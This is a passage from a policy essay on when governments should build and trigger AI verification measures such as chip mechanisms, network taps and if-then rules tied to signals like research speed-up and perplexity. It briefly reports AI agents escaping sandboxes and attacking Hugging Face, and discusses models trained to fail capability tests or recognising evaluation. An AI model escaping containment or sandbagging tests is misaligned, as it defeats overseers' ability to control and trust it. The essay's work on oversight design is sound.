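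Davidson leans towards the opposite order, stopping chip production first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing chips. He admits that software leaks more easily to hidden projects and that larger models may be easier to make safe. His order would also make verifiers depend mainly on equipment outside the chips, because few chips would have built-in mechanisms if the world nearly stopped making them.

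### Building now and activating later

Governments can get a measure ready before they start using it. They could pay for taps and conversion kits, test them, and store them or install them switched off, with agreed rules for when to activate them. This makes being early less harmful, because data centres avoid most of the disruption and exposure until activation. If it halved *a* while *b* stayed the same, the best start date would move from when the chance of the hazard is 5% to when it is about 2.6%.

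The main benefit is the option to act. A president who learns in 2028 that a laboratory has automated its research could order a weeks-long conversion instead of a shutdown. Governments can pay for this option in stages. Suppose an eighteen-month measure needs a year of design and testing and six months of production. Paying for the design and testing now, which is usually the cheaper part, would leave only the production. On the long forecast, production could then wait until the middle of 2027.

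Some people in the field argue that most of this work should wait. Fewer than a hundred people work full-time on verifying advanced AI, and an emergency might multiply that number by a hundred or more. Money spent on sophisticated hardware now would then achieve little compared with the much larger sums spent later, and governments would be unlikely to trust unfamiliar devices in the first days of a crisis. They conclude that specialists should concentrate on what leaders could use immediately, such as inspection procedures, export records and satellite images.

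This is a strong argument for putting the quick measures first. It is a much weaker argument for stopping work on the slow ones, because more money cannot make a factory produce and deliver a new generation of chips in a month, or give hostile testers the years they may need to find an enclosure's weaknesses. Trust also takes time to build, so if governments are likely to distrust new devices, they should start testing them together before the crisis.

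A second objection is that early designs may be wrong. Equipment that limits the links between racks would be of little use if developers learned to train models over slow connections. Once operators had installed thousands of units, officials might defend them instead of admitting that they no longer worked. Equipment that sits unused may also fail when someone needs it, and a hostile state would have had years to study it. Governments can reduce these risks by buying a few hundred units, using them on real workloads and paying people to attack them before ordering hundreds of thousands.

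The most serious objection is that governments may use whatever equipment exists. The critic who complained about missing procedures also pointed out that Plan A would give governments physical access to most of the world's AI activity. The plan's privacy rules are separate from the equipment, so a government could drop the rules and keep the access. The author who replied argued that surveillance would be even worse if a few companies or states controlled the best AI, and that the plan would still work if more customers' data stayed private.

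Both points have merit, but a promise not to look is weak protection. Designers should choose equipment that would reveal little even to a government that broke its promise. A tap that sends out only hashes would reveal much less than one that copies readable messages. An off-switch is harder to make safe, so governments should be more reluctant to install one before they have an agreement.

Having verification equipment ready could also encourage recklessness. A government that believes it can stop its AI companies within weeks may let them go closer to danger. That would be a mistake if the equipment had never worked at full scale, or if the warning came too late. Building the equipment early therefore helps only if governments also decide in advance what would make them use it.

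### What someone with long forecasts should still fund

The table applies the rule to the long forecast with lower ratios, for readers who doubt both the early forecasts and the claim that starting a year late is 19 times as bad as starting a year early.

| Cost of a late year, compared with an early one | Chance of the hazard when the measure should be ready | Start an 18-month measure by | Start a 7-year measure by |
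|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Autumn 2032 | Early 2027 |
| 4 times | 20% | Early 2028 | Summer 2022 |
| 9 times | 10% | End of 2026 | Mid-2021 |
| 19 times | 5% | Mid-2026 | End of 2020 |

Even a sceptic who thinks being a year early is as bad as being a year late should start on a measure that takes seven years early in 2027. Long forecasts mainly justify postponing the quick measures, though people often treat them as a reason to postpone everything.

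This sceptic should therefore support research on chip mechanisms first. Petrie and Aarne's proposed budget of at most $100 million is small compared with the cost of a single large data centre, and the research would not commit manufacturers to adding the mechanisms to their chips. The sceptic could wait for the results before supporting a mandate, which would be far more expensive and intrusive.

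Records of where chips go are also worth keeping, whichever forecast is right. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could ruin an agreement even if both the United States and China wanted one. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all of China's chips are, it can't prove that the missing ones aren't in a secret project. He said it matters more whether China knows where those chips are than whether the United States does. Each government could therefore start counting the chips in its own territory before there is a treaty.

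Diplomacy also takes few resources. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends it to keep open the option of international cooperation on automated AI research. Regular meetings between technical staff would help prevent accidents even if superhuman AI researchers never appeared. The talks might begin with biological and nuclear misuse, since Asia Society notes that neither country wants dangerous knowledge to spread to others and that the US Department of Energy already has experience testing models for nuclear risks.

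The sceptic can reasonably postpone mass-producing taps and conversion kits and sending inspectors to foreign laboratories. If being a year late is four times as bad as being a year early, a complete eighteen-month programme can wait until early 2028. A small pilot should start before then, because the eighteen-month estimate comes from informed guesses. If the pilot showed that the work takes four years, the start date would move to the summer of 2025.

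## Choose the signals that put a measure into force

Governments that have stored equipment, or installed it switched off, still have to decide when to use it. If officials leave that decision until an emergency, they will have to argue about the evidence and the response at the same time, while the affected companies lobby them about both. Under an *if-then rule*, the parties agree in advance to take a stated step if a stated signal appears.

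Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to automated AI research in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. They wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in response to the July letter from AI company staff, whose call to "pace" AI development they found vague. In their version, the government specifies which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

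Such a rule can appeal to people who disagree about forecasts. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate much research gives up little by accepting a threshold they think nobody is likely to reach, while someone who expects automation next year gets a promise of action. They would still have to agree on how to measure progress, because the sceptic would share the burden of a false alarm.

The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI, the American testing centre, write guidelines on risk thresholds, if-then commitments and how much human oversight automated research needs. It does not propose any numbers or ask companies to commit to the guidelines, and it does not think automation justifies a response yet. It sees most of the value in planning for the "day after" a sudden jump in ability. Such planning would be useful practice, but the guidelines cannot put a measure into force until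 somebody chooses a number.

The Institute's criteria for near-term policies are also good tests of a trigger. A policy should target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the danger never appears. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create powers that someone is likely to misuse.

### How early a signal has to appear

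A useful signal comes early enough to leave time to detect it, decide what to do and put the measure into force. Suppose evaluators check a company's progress every three months and the government takes two weeks to act. If operators have already installed network taps, switching them on might take another two weeks, so the signal must appear at least four months before the hazard. If nobody has built the taps, it must appear almost twenty-two months before. Few visible signs of a dangerous ability come that early, so governments have to rely on forecasts to decide when to have the taps built, but they can rely on measurements to decide when to switch them on.

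A planner also has to decide how many false alarms to accept. The arithmetic is the same as for start dates. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the signal implies a more than 5% chance that the hazard is close.

People with different forecasts can also draw different conclusions from the same signal. Suppose a signal would appear in 80% of years in which the hazard arrives and 10% of years in which it does not. The middle forecast gives a 25% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the signal would raise that to 73%. It would raise the long forecast's 5% to 30%. Under either forecast, the signal would justify switching on taps that are already in place, because a false alarm would do little harm. Under the long forecast, it would justify a long pause in training only if a miss would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false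 alarm. People with different forecasts may therefore find it easier to agree on a mild first response.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Warning time | How someone could game it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weeks or months, if developers declare runs in advance | Split the run, or rely on post-training and distillation | A harmless run waits for approval | An efficient but dangerous run gets no check |
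| Capability tests | None to several months, depending on when testing happens | Train the model to fail, or leave the best model untested | A useful model arrives late | Staff or customers use a dangerous model that they think is safe |
| Measured research speed-up | Perhaps half a year | Withhold data or choose a convenient baseline | A company loses ground to its rivals | Research may outrun every later check |
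| Serious incidents | None for the first, perhaps months for a worse one | Hide the incident or describe it as minor | A short, unnecessary pause | The same fault causes greater damage later |
| Forecasts | Years, with large errors | Choose forecasters who will give the desired answer | Equipment sits idle | Slow measures start too late |

Training compute is the easiest of these to count, but a fixed threshold can miss the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A lower threshold would help only until better methods reduced the compute needed again. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, which is a reason to watch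 a company's total compute as well as its largest training run.

Capability tests measure the hazard more directly, but they give little warning if testers wait for a model's release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A trigger for automated research should therefore depend on tests done as soon as training ends, before staff put the model to work. Testers would still have to allow for the possibility that a model might recognise it is being tested.

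The speed-up of research is the signal that best matches this hazard. Lifland and colleagues used a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for the autumn. If the part above one doubles every three months, as these figures roughly suggest, the speed-up would reach three in about March 2027 and ten about six and a half months later. That is enough warning to switch on existing equipment, but far too little to build new equipment. However, two points are a weak basis for a trend, and METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

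Capability can also jump for reasons other than automated research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A rule meant to detect automated research by a near-doubling in the rate of progress would have taken effect then by mistake. To help distinguish automated research from other causes, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

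Incidents are vivid evidence, but only if someone reports them. The Institute for Progress notes that the California and New York AI laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover any internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can greatly accelerate or automate AI research. "Unprompted" could be a large loophole, because staff normally prompt research agents.

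Companies sometimes respond to incidents on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, as Constantin reported. The company says the pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. Other companies may be less willing to accept that, so a rule should state the response beforehand.

Forecasts are too unstable to justify restrictions by themselves. Fist and colleagues cite a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. They also cite a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A rule tied to the first forecast could take effect years before a rule tied to the second. Forecasts are better suited to decisions that governments can easily reverse, such as paying for another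 year of hardware development.

### The dispute over perplexity

Evaluators can measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, so it could give an earlier signal than tests of the finished model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction: with natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

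OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made perplexity part of a wider proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their limits on superintelligence could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But as Constantin pointed out, the proposal doesn't give a number for that limit, say who would check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way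 of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of an opening offer, but the proposal is not yet a usable if-then rule.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objected to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal capability index.

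| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argues that developers could game the limit very easily, by changing how they train or test a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. He also objects that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,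 2026) relays another point from Kaplan's post, that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods.

Perplexity has defenders outside OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cotra calls it a natural metric for many ways of pacing AI, and another METR employee considers it much better than compute alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz agrees that it is useful but notes that OpenAI's pre-training score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity trigger would have given almost no warning of the improvements in those years.

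The score has since begun to change quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months instead of almost three years. Eighteen months at that rate would lower the loss by about 0.23, as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced the mathematical results. Perplexity could therefore help planners decide when to activate taps, but if they waited for this signal before ordering the taps, they would probably be too late. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this himself.

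A cap might cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure the result would transfer, because a cap would give companies a much stronger incentive to improve everything the cap doesn't limit. Even so, a delay of several months would be valuable if engineers used it to finish verification equipment.

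Each company currently tests itself on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasises. Outside evaluators could run every company's model on the same unpublished text and divide the total loss by the number of characters, because models split words into tokens differently. Rival states could run the same test in a sealed cluster without revealing the weights. A shared test would make comparisons fairer, but it would not show what a model learned after pre-training. Kaplan is right that a limit needs other measures too. He suggests tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

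### Current proposals and their timing

More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the count had passed 1,300 by August. The signatories asked for an international effort but set no threshold or date. An agreement between rival states would need hardware checks, and taps would be ready around June 2028 if engineers began work on them now.

Amodei's proposal is closer to an if-then rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Fourteen days is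 long enough for many automated tests, but an assessment like METR's, which took 77 days, would fit only near the upper end of Amodei's range.

A country could enforce this wait on its own companies through inspections and legal penalties. Fist and colleagues think this may already be feasible without new technology. Checking a rival state would be harder, because the verifier would need to know which model was doing the research. The verifier could use taps and recomputation to check that the work used only models on an approved list, which would exclude the new model until the wait ended.

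Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but they might use the model for months of research before seeking approval. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the most relevant to automated research, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the bills would need new hardware for ordinary domestic enforcement, although meters or taps could later check limits on compute.

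International proposals have even vaguer schedules. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported on 23 November. Alerts and outside tests can begin without special hardware, but independent oversight of rival states would eventually need it.

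The table uses the three forecasts to estimate the chance that a superhuman AI researcher exists before each proposal takes effect. It generously assumes that Congress passes the American measures at the end of June 2027.

| Proposal | Assumed date of effect | Short forecast | Middle forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER or MONITOR Act, or Amodei's wait, in force at once | End of June 2027 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
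| Guterres's framework, completed on time | Late November 2027 | 54% | 23% | 5% |
| Taps for the effort that the employees want | June 2028 | 68% | 33% | 9% |
| SAFE AI Act, after its 18-month delay | End of 2028 | 80% | 45% | 15% |

If planners want each measure ready before the chance of the hazard reaches 5%, all of these measures are too late on the short and middle forecasts. On the long forecast, only those in the first two rows would be in time, and Guterres's framework would have no time to spare. The Paris Call can't be tested this way because it has no date. Congress could improve the SAFE AI Act by having its evaluators and reporting rules start at once and allowing 18 months only for standards that need more work. Companies can adopt Amodei's wait immediately. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord six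 AI companies signed at the White House in September already covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories could add a common trigger to it without waiting for Congress.

### An example rule

The following example rule shows how a government could set the numbers that the Institute for Progress leaves open. The rule would apply separately to each leading American developer. It would use inspectors at first and add hardware checks when they are ready.

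| Part of the rule | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Signal | The rate at which the developer's best internal model improves on agreed capability tests, compared with its average rate before October 2025 |
| Measurer | CAISI staff and independent evaluators, working inside the company with unredacted data and reporting every three months. If the company withholds data, they treat the threshold as crossed |
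| Threshold | A central estimate of at least three times the earlier rate |
| Response | Within 14 days, the developer stops increasing the compute its models use for AI research. It puts any additional compute into serving customers, safety research or defence, and waits 90 days before using a stronger model for research. Inspectors check its job records. Once taps and recomputation are ready, they also check which models are running |
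| Review date | 1 July 2027, then every six months. The rule expires at the end of 2029 unless the government renews it |
| Condition for lifting the response | The developer's monitoring catches all 300 harmful actions that the measurers secretly plant in the work of its research agents |

If the monitoring catches all 300 planted actions, and they resemble real ones, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such actions. The developer can therefore resume faster research by improving its safeguards, even if AI progress remains rapid. The expiry date makes it harder for a government to keep emergency powers out of habit. Foreign developers would remain free to accelerate, so the government should offer the same rule to China from the start.

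METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, allows a rough calculation of the error rates. If each new measurement were equally precise, a true rate of two would cross the threshold of three in about 0.5% of measurements, which gives a 2% chance of a false alarm over a year. A true rate of four would cross it in about 96% of measurements, but a true rate of three would cross it in only half. A planner who feared misses more than false alarms could lower the threshold to 2.5. These figures cover only random error. METR's results also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable methods, so the parties should agree on the tests and the method of analysis before the first measurement.
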